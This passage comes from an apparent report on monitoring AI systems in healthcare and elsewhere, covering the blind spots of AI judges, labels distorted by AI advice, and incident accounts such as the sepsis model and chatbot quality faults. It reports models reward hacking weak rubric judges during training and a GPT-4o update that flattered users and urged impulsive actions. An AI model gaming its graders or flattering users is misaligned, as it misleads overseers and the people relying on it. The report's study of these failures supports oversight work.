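Output signals also predicted lost accuracy better on the study's main measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the truth. The best predictor was the shift in the average predicted probability. The representation signals did no better than assuming the same average loss for every alteration. However, a representation signal was the best predictor of losses in AUROC, so the choice between signals depends on what kind of accuracy matters. The study is good evidence that an alarm can be irrelevant. It is weak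 evidence about how often this happens with a good product in a hospital, because the alterations were artificial and both models fell short of the quality threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

There is little evidence from live use to settle that question. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of how medical AI performs after development. They included only 18, and not all of these followed systems in routine care. For now, the most defensible use of a drift alarm is to prompt a new test with labelled cases, as Kore and colleagues propose. The absence of an alarm is not a good reason to cancel a scheduled test.

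### What AI judges catch and miss

An AI judge can give a verdict on an output when ground truth is missing, but that verdict can be badly wrong about safety. Gershon and colleagues (2026) evaluated a decision-support system for children's medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that AI judges asked for a pass or fail verdict passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so they caught at most 11%.

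Yet the judges had agreed with physicians when scoring safety on a graded scale. They may have ranked the answers sensibly but set the pass mark too low. If so, a hospital could catch more unsafe answers by applying a stricter cut-off to the graded scores.

Moving the cut-off barely helps with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, created 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error, either a fact missing from the consultation record or something added or altered. They tested eight versions of a judge, which varied in whether it had to look for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times.

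They measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below its intact twin, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge scores a single note with no intact twin for comparison. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be due to chance. When told to look for missing information, the yes-or-no judges flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of intact notes.

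Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine, so they had a model list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

This is an improvement, but even at the better catch rate, almost two-thirds of these notes go undetected. If 1,000 of 10,000 notes had an omission, the single prompt would flag 369 of those 1,000 and also 558 intact notes. The thresholds also did not work on notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the method on its own notes.

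The low scores may partly reflect the judges' settings. Fox and colleagues did not let the eight judges reason before answering, to match the cost and speed of typical commercial use. One of the same designs, run on a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off, caught about 20% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of intact ones. But the gap between omissions and other errors remained. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that DeLucia and colleagues (2026) also found that judges could barely tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. When judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission.

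Human reviewers also miss omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. Their task differed from the judges' task, so the comparison is only rough.

Judges can also grade an agent's action log, which can reveal that the agent reached a correct answer by an unsafe route. Forbidden actions should be fairly easy to detect in a log, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Skipped steps may be harder to detect. If an agent prescribes a drug without checking the patient's allergies, the log contains no faulty action to find. Evidence from clinical notes suggests that a judge could miss the omission, although this would need to be tested on logs.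 A rule requiring a recorded allergy check before every prescription would be more dependable.

### How the instruction changes the number of errors

The audit of three AI scribes also measured how much the wording of the judge's instruction changed the error count. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 possible errors that a model had found in 115 notes and had a judge review each one twice, once under a strict instruction and once under a lenient one. Under the strict instruction, the judge had to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible. Under the lenient one, it had to confirm the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor. Both reviews used the same model, evidence and settings.

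| Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Much of the gap comes from different standards for what counts as an error. A strict panel of judges confirmed about 4% of the complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the lenient judge confirmed 89%. The choice of model also mattered. A judge from a different developer, given the same strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

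Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate. Some evidence suggests that the strict standard was stricter than most doctors would be. Two clinicians each reviewed a separate sample of possible errors that the strict panel had considered important but rejected. One judged all nine errors in the sample genuine, and the other judged all four genuine. The samples are small, and clinicians asked to check suspected errors may be inclined to confirm them.

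An error rate from an AI judge therefore means little without the judge's model and exact instruction. A hospital that compares two scribes has to use the same judge for both, and even that may not be enough, because the result can depend on the judge. The share of possible errors that the strict panel confirmed differed more than fourfold between the three products. Under the lenient instruction, the share differed by a factor of only 1.2, and two products swapped ranks.

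### The case for using judges anyway

The best argument for judges is that so much text would otherwise go unchecked. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that human assessment of a language model's answers cost $5 to $10 per answer in recent studies. At that price, checking a million notes once would cost $5 million to $10 million a week. A judge that catches most invented or altered facts is well worth having if the alternative is no check.

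Judges have also done much better on some safety tasks than they did in the pediatric evaluation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested them on chatbot conversations about suicide. Depending on the model, they identified 77% to 85% of the 106 ratings in which clinicians had agreed on a high potential for harm. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one that detected errors human reviewers had missed, such as an answer that wrongly included drugs not used for asthma.

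Experts are an imperfect standard. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a panel of AI judges with panels of experts who had scored the same diagnoses. The AI panel's scores were closer to the original experts' scores than those of a second group of people were, though the second group rescored only 30 cases.

AI judges can show close agreement on average and still share a tendency to be lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the answers, and the judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. When the judges disagreed with clinicians, they were mostly too lenient. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. Averaging several judges can't correct errors that all lean the same way. In the pediatric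 evaluation, too, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did.

The evidence supports using AI judges to find invented or altered content in large volumes of text, but not treating a pass as proof that an output is safe or complete, unless someone has measured the judge's catch rate for that kind of error. Correcting a judge's average with expert labels gives a better estimate of the error rate, but it does not identify the faulty notes that the judge passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 of which involved no human experts in checking the judges.

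### When the judge changes

Suppose the share of notes that a judge flags rises from 10% to 14% in a month. The scribe may have become worse, or the consultations may have become more complicated. The judge may also have become stricter, since its developer may update the underlying model without changing the product's name.

To tell these apart, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend regularly having the judge score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its verdicts on these cases change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same, the cause is more probably the scribe or the consultations. The fixed cases can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of consultation, so clinicians also have to label a random sample of recent notes without seeing its verdicts.

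The hospital can then use a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians and the judge disagree on these recent notes. Unlike a chart of positive results, this one uses expert labels, so it can detect errors the judge misses. If the scribe starts leaving out follow-up instructions and the judge's criteria do not mention them, the judge's scores will stay level while disagreement with the clinicians rises.

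## How an AI system's output distorts the evidence about its errors

Human review and continuous monitoring can fail together. Monitoring software charts how well the AI's outputs match the right answers, but it often takes those answers from people who saw the AI's output, or from events that the output helped to cause or prevent. If reviewers become careless, the charts may therefore not reveal it, and may even improve as oversight gets worse.

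### When reviewers' decisions become the ground truth

Suppose the organisation in the constructed example stores each reviewer's final decision as the correct answer, and software counts how often the AI's output differs from it. Reviewers catch 40 of the week's 100 wrong outputs, so the other 60 are recorded as correct. If we ignore mistaken overrides, the software counts 40 errors in 10,000 cases, which gives an error rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%.

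If the reviewers' catch rate then halves to 20%, they correct only 20 errors and the reported error rate falls to 0.2%. The system appears to have improved, although 80 errors a week now get past the reviewers instead of 60. In general:

- measured error rate = true error rate × catch rate

If the true error rate doubled to 2% while the catch rate halved, the error rate on the chart would stay at 0.4%. If reviewers accepted every output, the chart would show no errors. The software also counts mistaken overrides as AI errors, which raises the measured rate, so it may be too high or too low.

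*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this effect with 410 crowdworkers, who read excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston and chose the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Those who saw suggestions tended to adopt them, and the models scored significantly higher against their labels than against those of unaided workers.

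The workers who saw suggestions were no faster than the others. They also failed simple comprehension checks about as often, so an organisation could not have found the problem by looking for careless workers. But many of the excerpts had several defensible answers, so workers had more room to follow a suggestion than a radiologist has when looking for a large bleed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judgments such as whether a clinical note is complete than about detecting such a bleed.

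Contaminated labels do further damage if developers train the next version on them, because the errors that reviewers accepted become examples of correct answers.

### When the AI's advice prevents a label

Sometimes the AI's advice determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common blood tests. They simulated an alert that tells the doctor not to order a test when the model is nearly certain of the result. If the doctor agrees, the hospital never gets a result to compare with the prediction, so the remaining data contain too few easy cases.

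The models' AUROC, when calculated from the remaining results, was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital that didn't understand why might scrap a tool that was working as intended.

Missing labels can also make an AI look better than it is. If a hospital biopsies only the nodules that the AI flags, it will find the AI's false alarms but not the cancers that the AI called harmless. In a simplified simulation by Corbin and colleagues, a model had a true AUROC of 0.84, but the estimate was 0.68 when mostly hard cases had labels and 0.91 when mostly easy ones did.

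They correct for this by withholding a small share of alerts at random. Doctors then order those tests as usual, and the results stand in for the missing ones. If the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, each of these results gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. In the simulations, the weighted estimates recovered the true AUROC.

Suppose the AI advises against a confirming test in all 9,000 routine cases, making 45 errors, and doctors always comply. The hospital then has test results only for the 1,000 difficult cases, which contain 55 errors, so it measures an error rate of 5.5%. If it withholds the advice in 5% of routine cases, it gets another 450 results, with 2.25 errors on average. Multiplying those errors by 20 gives an estimate of 45 errors across all routine cases, so the estimated overall error rate is (55 + 45) ÷ 10,000, or 1%.

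That is only the average. The 450 results have a 10% chance of containing no errors, in which case the estimate drops to 0.55%. If the hospital withholds only 1% of the advice, it gets 90 results, which have a 64% chance of containing no errors, and each error they do contain counts as 100 errors. Corbin and colleagues likewise found that their estimates became more variable as the withheld share shrank.

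Doctors will ignore some alerts and order the test anyway, which also produces results. Corbin and colleagues leave these results out because a doctor's reasons for ignoring an alert may depend on information missing from the record. The hospital knows exactly how likely it is to withhold an alert, but it can only guess how likely a doctor is to ignore one.

### When a correct warning looks false

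Suppose an AI warns doctors that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 deteriorations. The hospital then records only 20 deteriorations, so 80 warnings look false when only 40 were.

The AI's apparent ability to find patients at risk falls too. If another 20 patients deteriorate without a warning, the AI actually identified 60 of 80, or 75%, but the records show only 20 of 40, or 50%. The AI looks worse as treatment becomes more effective, so a chart of outcomes could raise an alarm simply because doctors had started responding faster. A hospital that reacted by making the AI warn less often would lose some of the warnings that had prevented harm. Corbin and colleagues cite a 2019 article on such feedback, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*.

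To see why this is hard to correct, consider the three kinds of arrestee that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of bail decisions: "safe" ones who would not offend whatever the judge decides, "risky" ones who would offend either way, and "preventable" ones who would offend only if released. Patients can be divided in the same way. A safe patient and a preventable one both stay well after treatment, so their records may look the same. An expert reading the file later can judge whether the warning was reasonable, but usually can't know whether the patient would have deteriorated without it.

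### When a judge's scores choose the next version

Developers can also introduce errors by choosing whichever version an AI judge scores highest. Suppose they compare two versions of an AI scribe on 1,000 notes each. Version A invents a fact in 100 notes and omits one in another 100. Version B invents a fact in 40 and omits one in another 250. The judge catches 80% of inventions but only 10% of omissions, so, ignoring false alarms, it flags 90 of A's notes and 57 of B's. The developers choose B, even though 290 of its notes are flawed, compared with 200 of A's. If they then monitor B with the same judge, it will still miss most omissions, so B will continue to look better than A.

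Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that an AI judge used in this way has become part of the intervention it was built to measure. They cite a comparison of clinical texts in which replacing an expert panel with a judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of pairs. They also cite Afrasyab's 2026 study of a prompt meant to make medical models less overconfident. The prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

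The effect can be stronger when developers train a model on a judge's scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a score, and training gradually adjusts the model to score higher. For medical questions, the judge often checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises seeing a doctor", and software adds up the points.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way and had three stronger models check the judge's marking. With a weak judge, the trained model learned to exploit marking errors. Early in training on medical tasks, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave full credit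 when only half of a criterion was met, or for a claim that was not in the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar fault "vacuous credit".

Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to correctness or to leaving things out.

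*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in another medical model. Training raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

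The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missing decision with easy extras. In its tests, naming an extra item raised an answer's training score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave points only for meeting a whole group of them, the model recovered about a third of what it had lost on the physicians' criteria. The scoring method therefore matters, but most of the loss remained, so the two explanations could both be partly right.

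In both studies, AI models rather than clinicians graded the results, and neither study measured harm to patients. The effect also depends on the task, since the same kind of training improved performance on writing tasks. Still, the medical results are a good reason not to accept a rise in a judge's scores as evidence of better answers.

### What blinded labels and withheld advice can repair

Blinded expert labels on a random sample keep the AI's errors out of the ground truth, but they take experts' time to produce. The experts should see only information recorded before the AI answered, because later notes and treatments may reflect that answer.

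Blinded labels on new cases can also test a version of the system that a judge helped to choose. Abou Mrad and colleagues want assessors to compare it with the version it would replace, without knowing which is which or how the judge scored either version.

But an expert can't supply the result of a blood test that nobody took, or observe what would have happened to a patient without treatment. For these problems, an organisation can withhold the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases while still recording it.

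| Source of distortion | Blinded labels on a random sample | Advice withheld at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept the AI's errors | Correct it | Corrects it if unaided reviewers are accurate |
| Doctors skip tests on the AI's advice | Correct it only if the hospital runs the tests on the sample | Corrects it, with weights |
| Treatment prevents the predicted event | Usually can't correct it | Corrects it for groups, not for individual patients |
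| A judge's scores select the version | Correct it if the cases are new | Doesn't correct it |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used random withholding in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. A scoring formula based on age and criminal history recommends one or the other. The researchers calculated the recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but each recommendation had only a 50% chance of being shown to the judge. They call the design "single-blinded" because the arrestee did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, so the recommendation could affect the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

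Nobody can observe whether a person who had to pay bail would have offended if released without it. But if chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, researchers can calculate how recommendations change the number of unnecessary bail decisions without knowing the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of arrestees whose judge had no recommendation go free without bail and stay out of trouble, compared with 57% of those whose judge had one. Because the cases were divided at random, about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. Judges with a recommendation must therefore have required bail unnecessarily from a larger share of arrestees, by about 3 percentage points.

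In the trial, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the decisions did not become significantly more accurate. These are interim results for a simple formula, so they are weak evidence about modern AI systems. The design is also better at measuring whether advice helps than at measuring the AI's own error rate, for which it gives only a range.

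Another weakness of withholding advice is that reviewers may still be influenced by advice they saw earlier. They may have lost practice or assume that a case without an alert is safe. Either could make them do worse than people who had never used the AI, and the comparison would then exaggerate its benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

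One proposed design assigns reviewers, rather than cases, to different conditions. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose access at different times. Researchers can then separate the effect of first seeing the advice from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. This design removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise, so a small department may not have enough reviewers to use it.

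### When withholding advice is unethical

The case for withholding advice is strongest when nobody knows whether the advice helps and going without it could do little harm. In Dane County, judges without the recommendation still had their usual information about each case. If a doctor doesn't receive an alert about an unnecessary blood test, the patient has the test the doctor had already planned.

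Withholding a warning that is known to prevent serious harm is much harder to defend. In the invented hospital example, 100 warnings prevent 40 deteriorations. Withholding five of them at random would let two more patients deteriorate on average, unless doctors noticed the danger themselves. A more precise error rate does not justify that. Nor does it justify letting through unsafe outputs that an AI judge would have blocked, since an organisation can test the judge with planted examples instead.

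Giving everyone the AI system's advice is not necessarily safe, because an untested warning may lead to unnecessary treatment. A short trial that withholds the advice from some patients could expose fewer people to harm than years of use without a trial. The trial needs independent ethical review and a rule for when to stop it. Once the results show that the advice prevents serious harm, the hospital should stop withholding it.

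A hospital can learn some of the same things without withholding advice. A hospital that can't introduce an AI everywhere at once can choose at random which departments get it first. Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, which gives the hospital a label that the AI hasn't influenced while the patient still benefits from the advice. Recording these judgments takes extra time, and it does not solve the problem of prevented events, because doctors still act on the warnings. Alternatively, a hospital could withhold only warnings about minor problems, but it would then learn little about the accuracy of the serious ones.

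## Documented cases in which one method caught what others missed

In most experiments on oversight, researchers plant the errors, so they know where they are. Companies and hospitals have also published accounts of errors that arose in practice. The most useful accounts give dates and describe the checks in place, so readers can work out why one method missed an error and who eventually noticed it.

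### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on stored test questions before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and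 did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good test results and released the update.

Over the next two days, OpenAI watched early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI does not say how much it learned from users and how much from its own software, so the quick response can't be credited to automated monitoring.

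One weakness of the A/B tests was that OpenAI judged them by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added as a reward when training the update. A model that has learned to please users will probably please the users in the test as well. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

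The case is not evidence against blinded tests, because neither the offline evaluations nor the A/B tests used blinded expert labelling. A blinded test might have caught the problem if experts had compared old and new replies without knowing which was which, and if flattery had been among their criteria. The testers had an advantage because they could object to something that nobody had listed as a criterion.

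In hindsight, readers can easily give the testers' hunch too much credit. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out well. If they had doubts about every update, those doubts would not be a useful reason to stop one.

OpenAI nevertheless promised to give such judgments more weight. It said it would block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good, and it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned an early test phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

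After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Software could have counted these words from the start, but nobody had a reason to ask for it. The increases did not look alarming at the time, but OpenAI saw an even bigger one with GPT-5.4.

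### Faults that Claude's users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate faults in the systems that run the model (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

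The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

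A fault like this can be obvious to some users but barely change the average failure rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of correctly routed requests fail and 40% of misrouted ones do. A user stuck on the wrong server sees four times as many failures as usual from the first day. But if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to just 10.24%. Detecting that change reliably would take about 123,000 test requests, by the sample-size formula for detecting a change from a known rate. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate is 14.8% and about 340 requests are enough.

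The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, a bug in the software that translates Claude's calculations into machine instructions, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic's engineers exposed this bug when they removed an older workaround that had been masking it, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

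Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. According to Anthropic, these checks were not enough because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. It also says that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, and that the complaints were confusing because the three faults had different symptoms and many users saw normal performance. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

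Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and had reversed the changes behind the other two faults by 12 September. That day, in the status report *Model output quality* (2025), it told users that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. It has since added a test for unexpected characters, a simple rule check that would have suited the second fault. It also promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. For the first fault, running evaluations on those systems matters more than making them more sensitive, because a test sent directly to the right server can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong one.

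Users were again the first to notice when Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What Anthropic's checks found before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, but much faster answers |
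| Deletion of old reasoning after a long pause | 26 March | 10 April | No problem |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | No problem |

Anthropic's tests had measured a small loss of quality from the first change. Anthropic accepted it because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen, but users then said they would rather wait. A test can measure the loss of quality, but whether the extra speed is worth it depends on what users want.

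The second change introduced a bug. After an hour's pause, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

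Anthropic found the third problem, an instruction in the system prompt, with an evaluation. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. That test could have caught the problem before release, but Anthropic ran it only after users complained.

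By then the complaints were public. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered them in Fortune on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits to apologise. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, that every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests, and that it will be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality.

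The improvements promised in 2025 would probably not have prevented these problems. The earlier faults were in the servers that run the model, whereas the later ones were in the product built around it and did not affect developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface. Users complained about both because they see the finished product, but their complaints were a slow and imprecise warning and could not identify the cause. Both accounts come from the company whose product failed, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

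### The Epic sepsis model

Users are much less likely to notice an AI's error when the error is a failure to raise an alarm. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert:

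| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. It identified a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 of the sepsis cases, or 7%. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

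A nurse who responds to a false alert can see that the patient is well. But if the model gives no alert and a doctor diagnoses sepsis anyway, nobody has a reason to record an AI error. Very few hospitals would routinely check the patients without an alert.

The study identified sepsis by applying fixed criteria to diagnostic codes and clinical data. No experts labelled the cases, so it was not strictly a blinded evaluation. It still had two of the main strengths of one, because it included cases that the AI had not flagged and its labels did not depend on the AI's scores. The researchers also excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received the AI's alerts, so the alerts had little chance to influence the outcomes.

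Epic disputed the findings. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected to the choice of threshold and pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more patients, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

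Later research also found that the model used some information that exists only because a doctor already suspects an infection, such as an order for antibiotics. When researchers restricted it to data from before patients had received tests or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A validation that ignores timing can therefore credit a model with predicting what the doctor has already noticed.

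Epic has since rebuilt the model. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own data (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). It came out in November 2022, but a large independent test across several health systems came more than three years later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background.

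The new version is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and if they count as misses, the model caught about 42% there. The sepsis labels also aren't entirely independent of the AI, since they rely on orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. Sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

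A good evaluation helps only if someone acts on it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it.

### An alarm that software could have raised first

People were also the first to warn that the same sepsis model was producing too many alerts, although software could easily have done so. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients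 with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

The weekly figures can be used to check when a CUSUM chart would have gone off. With the eight weeks before the first cases as the baseline, a chart of the number of alerts (allowance 0.5, limit 4) goes off in the fourth week after the first case, about when Michigan paused the model. A chart of the share of patients with an alert goes off by the third week, because the falling number of patients doesn't affect it. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight. It also combines 24 hospitals, and figures for a single hospital would be noisier.

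The extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure the model's accuracy. The nurses complained that they could not cope with so many alerts, which was a problem whether or not the alerts were correct.

Well-documented cases in which automated monitoring gave the first warning of an AI system's errors are hard to find. The closest is a general claim by OpenAI, reported by IT Brief UK, that software monitoring its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. The claim doesn't include a dated example, so outsiders can't tell what the software caught first or whether it mattered. They also can't tell what share of all errors the software caught, because it and the employees may have missed the same ones.

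### Why published cases can't show which method is best

A single case can prove that a method has a blind spot if it shows why the method missed the problem. Otherwise, the miss may just be bad luck. OpenAI's release tests had no measure of sycophancy, so repeating them would not have revealed it. Hospitals that looked only at the sepsis model's alerts could not have counted the patients it missed, however many alerts they checked.

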